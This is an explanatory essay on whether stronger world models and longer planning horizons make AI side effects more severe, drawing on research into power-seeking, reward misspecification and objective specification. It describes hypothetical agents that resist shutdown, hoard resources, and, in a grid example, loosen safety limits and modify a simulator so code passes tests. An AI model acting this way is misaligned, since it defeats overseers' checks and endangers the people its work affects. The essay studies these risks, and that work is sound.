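# How planning and world-modelling capability changes the severity of AI side effects

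## What side effects, severity, world models and planning horizons are

An AI system works toward an objective, such as a reward function that scores its actions or a user's written instruction. The objective describes a task but leaves out most other things people care about. A side effect is a change to the world that the system causes while pursuing its objective, and that its designers and users neither asked for nor want. Whether side effects get worse as systems predict their surroundings better and plan further ahead is disputed, and the question needs careful wording because "worse" can mean more frequent, more damaging, or both.

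### What counts as a side effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose makers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. On the road, the car drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes pedestrians. It does this without any malfunction, because it minimises travel time and its model of the road leaves out people's dislike of being splashed, so driving fast through puddles is its best option. The car's proxy objective, which is the objective it actually pursues, is a short trip within the traffic rules, and this only approximates what people want from a car.

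*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the general problem earlier, using the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and no designer can list everything. The paper argued that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. It suggested penalising change to the environment as one remedy. It also placed side effects among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", because the fault lies in the objective.

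Saisubramanian and colleagues put more weight on gaps in the agent's knowledge. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The objective suited the passengers, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds, which engineers later added. Better prediction fixes a case like this, but it does not by itself fix the puddle case, because a car that predicted the splash exactly would still have no reason to slow down if its objective gave the splash no weight.

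Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system scores well on its proxy objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, that disables its own vision so that it finds none. The office stays dirty, whereas the robot with the box does deliver it. Malfunction and misuse also fall outside the definition. A car whose brakes fail is no longer pursuing its objective competently, and a car that somebody steers into a crowd does what that person wants. One incident can involve more than one of these. If a system breaks into a neighbouring computer to read the answers to its own test, it hacks its reward, and the harm to the computer's owner is a side effect.

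Malfunction is the hardest of these to distinguish, because many current systems behave differently each time they run. Incoherence is the share of a system's error that varies from run to run. A car that swerves without cause on one trip in fifty makes an incoherent error, which may well do more harm than the consistent error of a car that drives through every puddle at full speed.

The puddle car is an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Many newer agents are language models that operate software. The damage they can do depends on their access, meaning the tools, permissions, credentials and network connections that someone has given them or that they can reach. An out-of-scope action goes beyond what the task or its instructions allowed. Some out-of-scope actions also cause side effects, as when a coding agent deletes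 a colleague's files to free disk space. But an agent that opens a folder it had no permission to read may harm nobody, and one that follows its instructions exactly may still take down a website that depended on the old code.

### Runs, rate and severity

The expected harm from side effects is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of runs} \times \text{rate} \times \text{average severity}$$

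The rate is how often side effects of a given kind occur per run, task or hour. Severity is how bad a single side effect is, including the size of the damage, the number of people or systems it reaches, how hard it is to undo and how long it goes unnoticed. Saisubramanian and colleagues' taxonomy also treats severity and frequency as separate properties, and it lists reversibility and whether the agent can observe the effect as two more. For example, scratches on a wall can be painted over, though the robot may need someone else to do it, whereas no one can restore a broken vase.

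The rate of side effects doesn't measure their severity, so total harm can rise even as the rate falls. Suppose an agent causes side effects in 20 of 1,000 runs, and each takes an average of ten hours to repair. Its successor causes them in only 5 of 1,000 runs, but each takes an average of 100 hours to repair. The rate has fallen by three quarters, while total repair time has risen from 200 hours to 500.

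Average severity can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that 18 of the first agent's 20 side effects cause one hour of harm each and the other two cause 91 hours each. An update that removes only the 18 small ones raises average severity from 10 hours to 91, although no individual accident is worse and total harm has fallen slightly, from 200 hours to 182. If people then trust the agent more and run it ten times as often, the total rises to 1,820 hours. Comparing two systems therefore requires the spread of outcomes and the amount of use as well as the averages. It also requires a large sample, since a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

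### World models and planning horizons

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. It may be separate software or something the system has learned inside its network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term about as broadly, and notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. The puddle car's model fits that description, which is partly why the car causes side effects. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the usual form is a transition function, which gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy is the rule that selects actions. An agent plans when it runs candidate actions through its world model, scores the predicted outcomes against its objective and takes the action that scores best.

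The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, the consequences of an action count in choosing it. Reinforcement learning usually sets it through a discount factor $\gamma$ between zero and one. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, the agent maximises the return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step. With $\gamma$ near zero the agent is short-sighted, and with $\gamma$ near one it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as much as that number of steps without discounting, and *POMRL* (2022) uses this quantity as the effective planning horizon. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The cut-off is soft. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 100 steps away still hold about 37 percent of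 the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also expresses the horizon as a half-life, which for the same $\gamma$ comes to about 69 steps.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the horizon alone changes an agent's decision. The agent stands at a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. An agent with a very small $\gamma$ hardly counts the gain, and one with a very large $\gamma$ counts the later loss almost in full. Both go left, and only agents with a $\gamma$ in between go right. The loss affects the far-sighted agent's choice because the reward function includes it. If the loss fell on a bystander instead and the reward function left it out, a longer horizon would not make the agent count it.

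Language-model agents need no separate simulator to plan. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and Zhu shows what this yields when the text records an agent's observations and actions in order. With history $h$, task $g$, next action $a$ and next observation $o$,

$$p(o, a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o \mid h, a, g)$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model, and one network can learn both through the same training. An agent that has learned both can write down several commands it might run and what it expects each to do, compare the expected results with the task, and only then act. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two systems of this type. RAP places a language model inside a tree search, where the model simulates the consequences of candidate reasoning steps and a reward function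 scores the partial solutions. WebDreamer does the same for clicks and typing on web pages, and it did better than purely reactive agents on a benchmark of web tasks.

The quality of these predictions is less settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as contested whether language models have world models, and cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's position that such models lack them in principle. The evidence reviewed in *WMLLM* (2026) is more favourable for predictions over short stretches, but their reliability and consistency are limited over long ones. Zhu warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee good predictions for unfamiliar interventions.

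Nobody sets a discount factor when a language model runs as an agent, so we have to infer its planning horizon from its behaviour. The length of the tasks it can finish is one imperfect sign, because an agent can work through a long list of unrelated chores without planning beyond the current one.

### Why the two abilities go together

Long plans require very accurate predictions. If an agent predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps of a plan right only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, this rises to 90 percent. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning over the true horizon. In the experiments in *POMRL*, more data reduced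 the loss from planning and raised the best discount factor, which means that looking further ahead helped once the model was good enough.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction, from long-range competence to prediction. Their agent receives goals made of sub-goals that it must complete in order, such as reaching one state eventually and another at the very next step. The number of sub-goals is the depth $n$. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have. An observer who sees only how such an agent responds to goals can then estimate every transition probability. Where the true probability is $p$, the estimate is off by at most

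$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)\,(n-1)}}$$

In the proof, an observer repeatedly asks the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.35. One goal succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 presses, and the other succeeds if it opens more often than that. The observer sets up the choice so that the agent's first action reveals which goal it picked. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed, so as the observer raises $k$, the agent switches goals when $k$ is near 35.

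The error shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of depth. For a transition with probability one half and a failure rate of 10 percent, the bound on the error is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.037 at depth 401. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it keeps some minimum level of success on deep enough goals. A myopic agent does not need such a model, because it pursues only outcomes that follow immediately from its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from the behaviour of an optimal myopic agent.

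The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities stay fixed over time. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. It must also stay within its failure rate on all goals of the given depth, although the proof uses only a small subset of them. Because this last condition is demanding, the researchers also tested agents that don't meet it, trained in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely on some goals, the average error of the recovered model still fell with depth about as fast as predicted. This is encouraging, but an office network has far more than 20 states.

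Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions and showed that the result still holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided the failure rate stays below one half. He also pointed out that the goals in his proof for partly hidden environments demand little planning, because an agent can satisfy them by moving at random after its first choice, and that the result might be false if slowness were penalised. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan.

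Side effects raise a further difficulty because they mostly happen in parts of the world that the task does not pass through. The error bound is loose for rare transitions, relative to their true probability, so an agent can perform well without having learned them. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of suboptimal agents, no single failure rate holds over all goals once depth can grow without limit. An observer can certify accuracy only on particular transitions, and the paper notes that an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of dynamics irrelevant to its goal. A delivery robot may know its whole route but be unable to usefully predict what its wheels do to the floor. Success at longer tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent can predict what it needs to reach its goal, but weaker evidence that it can foresee its side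 effects.

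## The case that better prediction and longer plans make side effects worse

Many AI safety researchers expect side effects to get worse as agents predict better and plan further ahead, because an agent with an incomplete objective uses its extra foresight only to pursue that objective.

### A hydroelectric plant and a wetland

Imagine a program that schedules the water flow of a hydroelectric plant and earns reward only for electricity. Normal operation produces 10 units a day. The program could instead divert a river into the reservoir, which would dry out a wetland. The plant would then produce nothing for 5 days during the changeover and 14 units a day after that. Over a horizon of $H$ days, normal operation yields $10H$ and the diversion yields $14(H-5)$, so the diversion scores higher once $H$ exceeds 17.5 days.

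The program may also be unsure whether the diversion will work. If a failed diversion yields no electricity at all, the program diverts the river only when its estimated probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{10H}{14(H-5)}$$

| Horizon (days) | Normal running | Diversion, if it works | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 28 | not worthwhile even if certain |
| 17 | 170 | 168 | not worthwhile even if certain |
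| 18 | 180 | 182 | 0.989 |
| 30 | 300 | 350 | 0.857 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,330 | 0.752 |

The program diverts the river only if its horizon is long enough and it is confident enough of success. The required probability never falls below $10/14$, or about 0.714, so a program that is only 70 percent sure of success leaves the river alone at any horizon. If a better model raises its estimate to 90 percent, the program diverts the river at any horizon above about 24 days. With a two-week horizon, the program would leave the river alone even with a perfect model.

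The harm appears suddenly as the planning horizon grows. If success is certain, the wetland keeps all its water at a horizon of 17 days and loses it all at 18, for about 1 percent more electricity. This is the type of trade that Amodei and colleagues warned of. Tests of the program at horizons of 5, 10 and 15 days would show no harm and no trend towards it. With a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, the change happens at a $\gamma$ of about 0.935, which is an effective horizon of about 15 days.

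A better model sometimes spares the wetland. If the diversion would fail, an overconfident program dries out the wetland and gets no electricity, whereas a well-informed one leaves the river alone. The effect of still longer horizons is also unclear. Suppose that flooding the whole valley would yield nothing for 60 days and then 20 units a day. Flooding would overtake the diversion at a horizon of about 188 days, and the damage would increase again. But if covering the plant's roofs with solar panels had the same yields, the longer horizon would save the wetland. The case for rising severity therefore needs a reason to expect the highest-scoring plans to be harmful.

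### Competition for resources

A longer horizon gives an agent more plans to choose from. With 5 possible actions at each step, there are 125 plans of three steps and about 9.8 million plans of ten steps. If one plan in a million gets an unusually high score by wrecking something, a three-step planner almost certainly has no such plan, while a ten-step planner has about ten. A better world model helps the agent tell these plans apart from the millions that would fail. Adding plans can never lower the best available score on the proxy objective, but the best-scoring plan can still be terrible in every respect that the objective omits. The larger set also contains more harmless plans with high scores, though, so the number of plans alone doesn't show that side effects get worse.

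Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason why an agent might choose the harmful plans. In their model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, and the agent's objective covers only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value there. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

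Their example is a recommender system that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The system's objective covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, which is worse than at the start. The score on the objective rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so the designers can't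 tell from it when the system should stop.

The loss in this version is modest because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. At least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very far, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute are roughly enough to ensure the second condition. Under these conditions, the agent eventually makes people worse off than at any starting point, whichever attributes the designers put in the objective.

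The model makes a strong assumption, that lowering any attribute frees something useful. This is true of the wetland, because water left there can't fill the reservoir, but the colour of the plant's buildings doesn't affect electricity, so the program has no reason to change it. The model therefore predicts severe damage to things that are in the way of the objective or made of resources the program can use, and gives no reason to expect damage elsewhere.

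The model also has no planning horizon and no world model. The agent keeps improving its score until it can go no further, so the theorems are relevant to capability only if more capable agents improve their scores further in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this on trained agents of different capacity in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the agent must keep every attribute missing from its objective at its starting value, each gain in its score is a real gain for people. Alternatively, people can replace the objective at regular intervals with one covering the attributes that currently matter most to them. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. If it may waste resources, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed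 to be safe. Regular updates therefore become less reliable as an agent gets more done between updates. This supports the worry about capability, although it concerns speed more than foresight.

### Keeping options open

A separate argument is that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any long project, so an agent planning one has reason to seek them. An agent that takes resources from other people causes larger side effects, and one that resists shutdown causes side effects that are harder to stop.

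Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of this tendency. They define the power of a state as the average reward that the best policy could collect from there on, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$, starting in state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in that state, and the fraction in front converts the discounted sum into an average per step.

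In their main example, an agent chooses once between shutting down for good, entering a left room and entering a right room. The left room has one state where the agent can stay and another that it can visit only every other step. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The right room therefore offers a copy of every option in the left room, and more. If a reward function makes the left room better, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes the right room better. So at every discount factor, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour going right as going left.

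The discount factor still affects how strong the tendency is, and longer horizons favour survival and open options more. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ near zero considers only the state it enters next, so each of the three moves is best in a third of cases. With $\gamma$ near one, the agent considers where it can spend the rest of time, and going right is best in about 47 percent of cases, going left in 29 percent and shutting down in 24 percent. The difference grows with the size of the environment. If the right room had 1,000 states where the agent could stay, shutting down would be best in only about one case in a thousand.

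Environments rarely have such neat symmetry. Turner and colleagues have a theorem that applies to more environments, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time ($\gamma = 1$). Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent remains in one state forever. They conjecture that with $\gamma$ close to one, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. So the step that matters most for side effects, from keeping options open to harming other people, is unproven. One of their examples even suggests the opposite. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase tends to avoid breaking it straight away, because a broken vase leaves the robot with fewer options.

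*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a far-sighted agent can turn a small flaw in its reward function into hoarding. The flaw is a small reward for something that is only a means to the real goal. Suppose a company wants its agent to finish projects and gives it a reward of $M$ for each. It also gives the agent $M/20$ for every day it holds a large budget, because budgets help to finish projects. Finishing a project uses up the budget, which takes 100 days to rebuild. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, holding the budget forever is worth only $M/2$ to the agent, so it finishes the project. With the same reward function and $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the budget forever is worth $5M$, so the agent never finishes anything.

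### What counting reward functions can show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the use of these theorems to argue that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He argues that the theorems at best support the weaker claims. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also reports formal work by Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but argued that disempowering humans might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact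 with.

The argument that side effects get worse doesn't depend on the claim that they become catastrophic. An agent that takes over a whole department's computing quota to finish sooner causes a worse side effect than one that takes over a single colleague's, but neither is a catastrophe. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions is a more serious problem for the argument, because it also applies to mild power-seeking.

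He asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent could move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same and not seek them out, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

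A related objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. If it values being shut down above all else, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to do something else. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, acknowledging that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

These objections seem to rule out using the theorems to estimate how likely power-seeking is. They are weaker against the conditional claim that a longer horizon makes acquiring resources more worthwhile if more resources would raise an agent's score on its actual objective. The hydroelectric program is an example, since its behaviour follows from one known objective without any counting.

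### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that knows exactly how its environment responds to every policy and selects the policy that maximises a proxy reward. They ask how much information about people's real preferences this proxy must contain to avoid a catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the contemporary value is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent. The primordial value is the best expected result when an agent has full knowledge of the environment but optimises a reward function that contains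 no information about people's preferences. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They therefore have in mind settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent has to be competent to cause harm. In their thought experiment, a coding agent at an electricity company maintains the software for the power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Now suppose it is highly capable, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit.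 The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the next one could be a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers could patch this particular failure once they knew of it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Theorem 1 puts a number on this. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of its environment can bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. Designers must write the objective before they know which outcomes will be possible. In effect, they need a list of good outcomes long enough that at least one will turn out to be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the list needs about a million entries. The theorem states that a proxy reward $\hat r$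 that keeps the agent above the safety threshold must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and the baseline $b$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The term $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures, in bits, how different two coins are if one lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $b$. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is

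$$10^6 \times \left(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\right) \approx 2.33 \text{ million bits}$$

This is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If people supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but possible. The bound becomes prohibitive if attainability is far lower. At one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes.

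Marklund and colleagues calculate that the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however much data a full description of an outcome would take. They also suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full takes much more information than this bound requires.

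The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is. Human preferences don't work this way, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. In a second theorem, they divide outcomes into groups that each share a single reward, with rewards independent between groups. The bound keeps its form but now uses the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

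The bound depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable together. Suppose that each group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, in an environment without randomness. If the outcomes in a group are always attainable together, the bound remains 2.33 million bits. If they are attainable independently of one another, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits with the same threshold and baseline. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, but a broad group such as "the grid runs normally and its safety limits stay where they are" seems closer to the second case, since a competent agent can almost always reach some version of it. Theorem 1 also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good, although operators know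 that leaving a working grid alone usually turns out fine. The theorem convincingly explains how specification could become impossible if preferences had very little structure, but it does not show that human preferences have so little.

### Limits on optimisation

Marklund and colleagues draw a practical conclusion they call Goldilocks' Law. Designers can penalise the agent for moving away from a harmless baseline policy, rather than letting it simply maximise the proxy reward. A parameter $\lambda$, the optimisation pressure, sets how much the proxy reward counts relative to this penalty. They prove that however little information designers supply, some proxy reward and some value of $\lambda$ will let the agent do better than the contemporary value, provided only that the harmless policies sometimes differ in quality.

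The theorem gives no method for finding this value, and a small error can have a large effect. Suppose a million ordinary policies each have a proxy reward of 1 and a single extreme policy has a proxy reward of 10. With a penalty of this type, the agent chooses the extreme policy about 0.8 percent of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 98.5 percent of the time at $\lambda = 2$. As with the wetland, behaviour changes abruptly even though capability changes smoothly. Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. Both methods also limit what the system can achieve, so commercial pressure discourages their use.

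These limits are less useful if the agent can tamper with the measurements that designers rely on. The grid agent does this when it modifies the simulator, whereas loosening the safety limits only exploits what the tests don't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that there is a capability threshold below which agents exploit gaps in their evaluation and above which they actively degrade it. If this is right, improving an agent could cause a worse kind of failure that is also harder to detect. But their formal analysis is only partial, and developers can't yet use the conjecture to predict the level of capability at which the threshold would occur.

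Wang and Huang prove that the number of things evaluators need to check grows with the square of the number of tools an agent has, assuming that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact in ways that need separate checking. If 10 percent of pairs interact and evaluators can check one thing per tool, they cover at most about 69 percent of what needs checking with 10 tools and 17 percent with 100. Unnoticed side effects therefore become more likely as agents gain tools, but this would happen even if the agents planned no further ahead than before.

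### Trained systems and ideal planners

The theorems of Turner and Marklund and their colleagues concern agents that find the best policy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent optimises indefinitely. No real system does either in a complicated environment. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over because the field is trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. That extension answers the objection that only a perfect planner would seek power, but not Thorstad's question about which objectives training produces.

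Marklund and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about their own results. Developers usually stop training early and freeze the system before deploying it, so the deployed system does not explicitly optimise anything. They leave the question of whether it behaves as if it did to future research. Their theorems also apply only to objectives that score outcomes, so they don't cover training a system to imitate human actions, which scores the actions themselves. Relying on imitation, however, means giving up much of the hope that AI systems will do things people don't know how to do.

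Thorstad adds that language models no longer receive their goals as crude formulas. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. By the same reasoning, a language model that schedules a hydroelectric plant might spare the wetland even if its instructions mention only electricity. This possibility weakens arguments that treat the written instruction as the whole objective. However, a single conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do over a long task, and a model can know that people would object to a plan without giving their objections enough weight.

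Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, raised an objection about planning horizons in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself. He agrees that training could easily teach systems to deceive people, but says developers do not run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a year. They might use tasks that last "a week or a month at most", and he thinks the natural prediction is that a system will learn to get as much reward as possible within that time, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world, he argues, requires goals with a much longer horizon. Shah says he knows of no argument that rules out short-horizon training producing such goals, but he does not think people should expect it by default.

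The difference between a week and a month can matter. The hydroelectric program never diverts the river with a 7-day horizon, but with a 30-day horizon it does so whenever it is at least 86 percent sure of success. Shah's argument is also about catastrophic misalignment, and less extreme side effects can still be severe when an agent has no long-term goal. A horizon limits which consequences an agent considers, but not how long the damage lasts. An agent trained on week-long tasks could delete a company's only copy of its records to save an hour. The incidents of 2026 are a better test of how much harm such agents do than any of these theorems.

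Shah's reasoning depends on longer horizons being more dangerous, and it is reassuring only because current training tasks are short. By the same reasoning, agents trained on tasks that take many months would develop goals that extend over many months, which would give them a stronger incentive to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

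## The case that better prediction makes side effects avoidable

An agent can deliberately avoid only the side effects it predicts. Better world models should therefore make agents safer, as long as their objectives or an outside check count predicted harm against an action. Much of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds.

### Side effects that come from ignorance

A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and got caught in it. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite both as cases where an agent did its task reasonably well given what it knew. Neither machine needed a different goal to avoid the harm. If the first had predicted the smear, its goal of cleaning the floor would have been reason enough to stop.

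They give three reasons why an agent's model may lack such knowledge. Designers find it hard to identify side effects in advance. Agents also work in places that differ from those where developers tested them. The problem with hair, for example, emerged only after the cleaners went on sale in Asia. Finally, people's preferences vary and are hard to encode. Better prediction helps with the first two problems but much less with the third, because an agent can see the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. It has to learn this from people, whose feedback is expensive to collect and sometimes biased or late.

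Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, measured the effect of missing knowledge directly. Planners often save computing time by ignoring unlikely outcomes. For example, a delivery robot moving fast along a pavement may have a 10 percent chance of sliding into the street. If its simplified model leaves sliding out, a robot that slides must stop in traffic to work out a new plan. The researchers counted a side effect each time an agent reached a risky state without a plan.

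Their remedy restores the full model only where the agent has at least a 25 percent chance of reaching a risky state, and keeps only the most likely outcome elsewhere. They compared it with two simplifications applied uniformly across all states, using three simulated tasks, one of which drew on real charging records from electric cars on a university campus.

| Task | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes everywhere | Full detail near risky states |
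|---|---|---|---|
| Electric-car charging (4 versions) | 11.9 to 19.9 | 6.6 to 12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack (6 versions) | 20.8 to 28.0 | 0 to 16.3 | 0 to 17.0 |
| Sailing (6 versions) | 9.6 to 52.9 | 11.6 to 33.2 | 0 to 13.3 |

Restoring detail near the risks produced fewer side effects than the crudest model in every version, and fewer than the two-outcome model in all but three racetrack versions, one of which was a tie. In the charging task, it also kept costs within about 11 percent of the optimum, compared with 28 to 39 percent for the crudest model, and saved at least a fifth of the planning time. But a partial improvement in the wrong places can increase side effects. In one sailing version, modelling two outcomes everywhere instead of one raised the average number of side effects over 100 trials from 9.6 to 33.2.

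This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. Side effects of this type are defined as cases where the planner lacks a plan, so a planner with the full model has none. The finding is that a planner can get most of the full model's benefit with little computation. People also told the planner which states were risky. In the charging task, the objective already included a large penalty for leaving the owner without enough charge, so the agent had a reason to avoid the harm and only needed to be able to predict it.

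### Putting a price on the wetland

The hydroelectric program of the previous section had no such reason, because its objective counted only electricity. Suppose its designers now subtract a one-off charge $C$ if the wetland dries out, and the program's model gives this a probability $q$. If the diversion is certain to work, its advantage over normal running across a horizon of $H$ days is

$$4H - 70 - qC$$

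With $q = 1$ and a horizon of 30 days, any charge above 50 stops the diversion. At 100 days the diversion gains 330 units, so the charge must exceed 330, and at 365 days it must exceed 1,390. However large a fixed charge is, a program that plans far enough ahead will still make the diversion.

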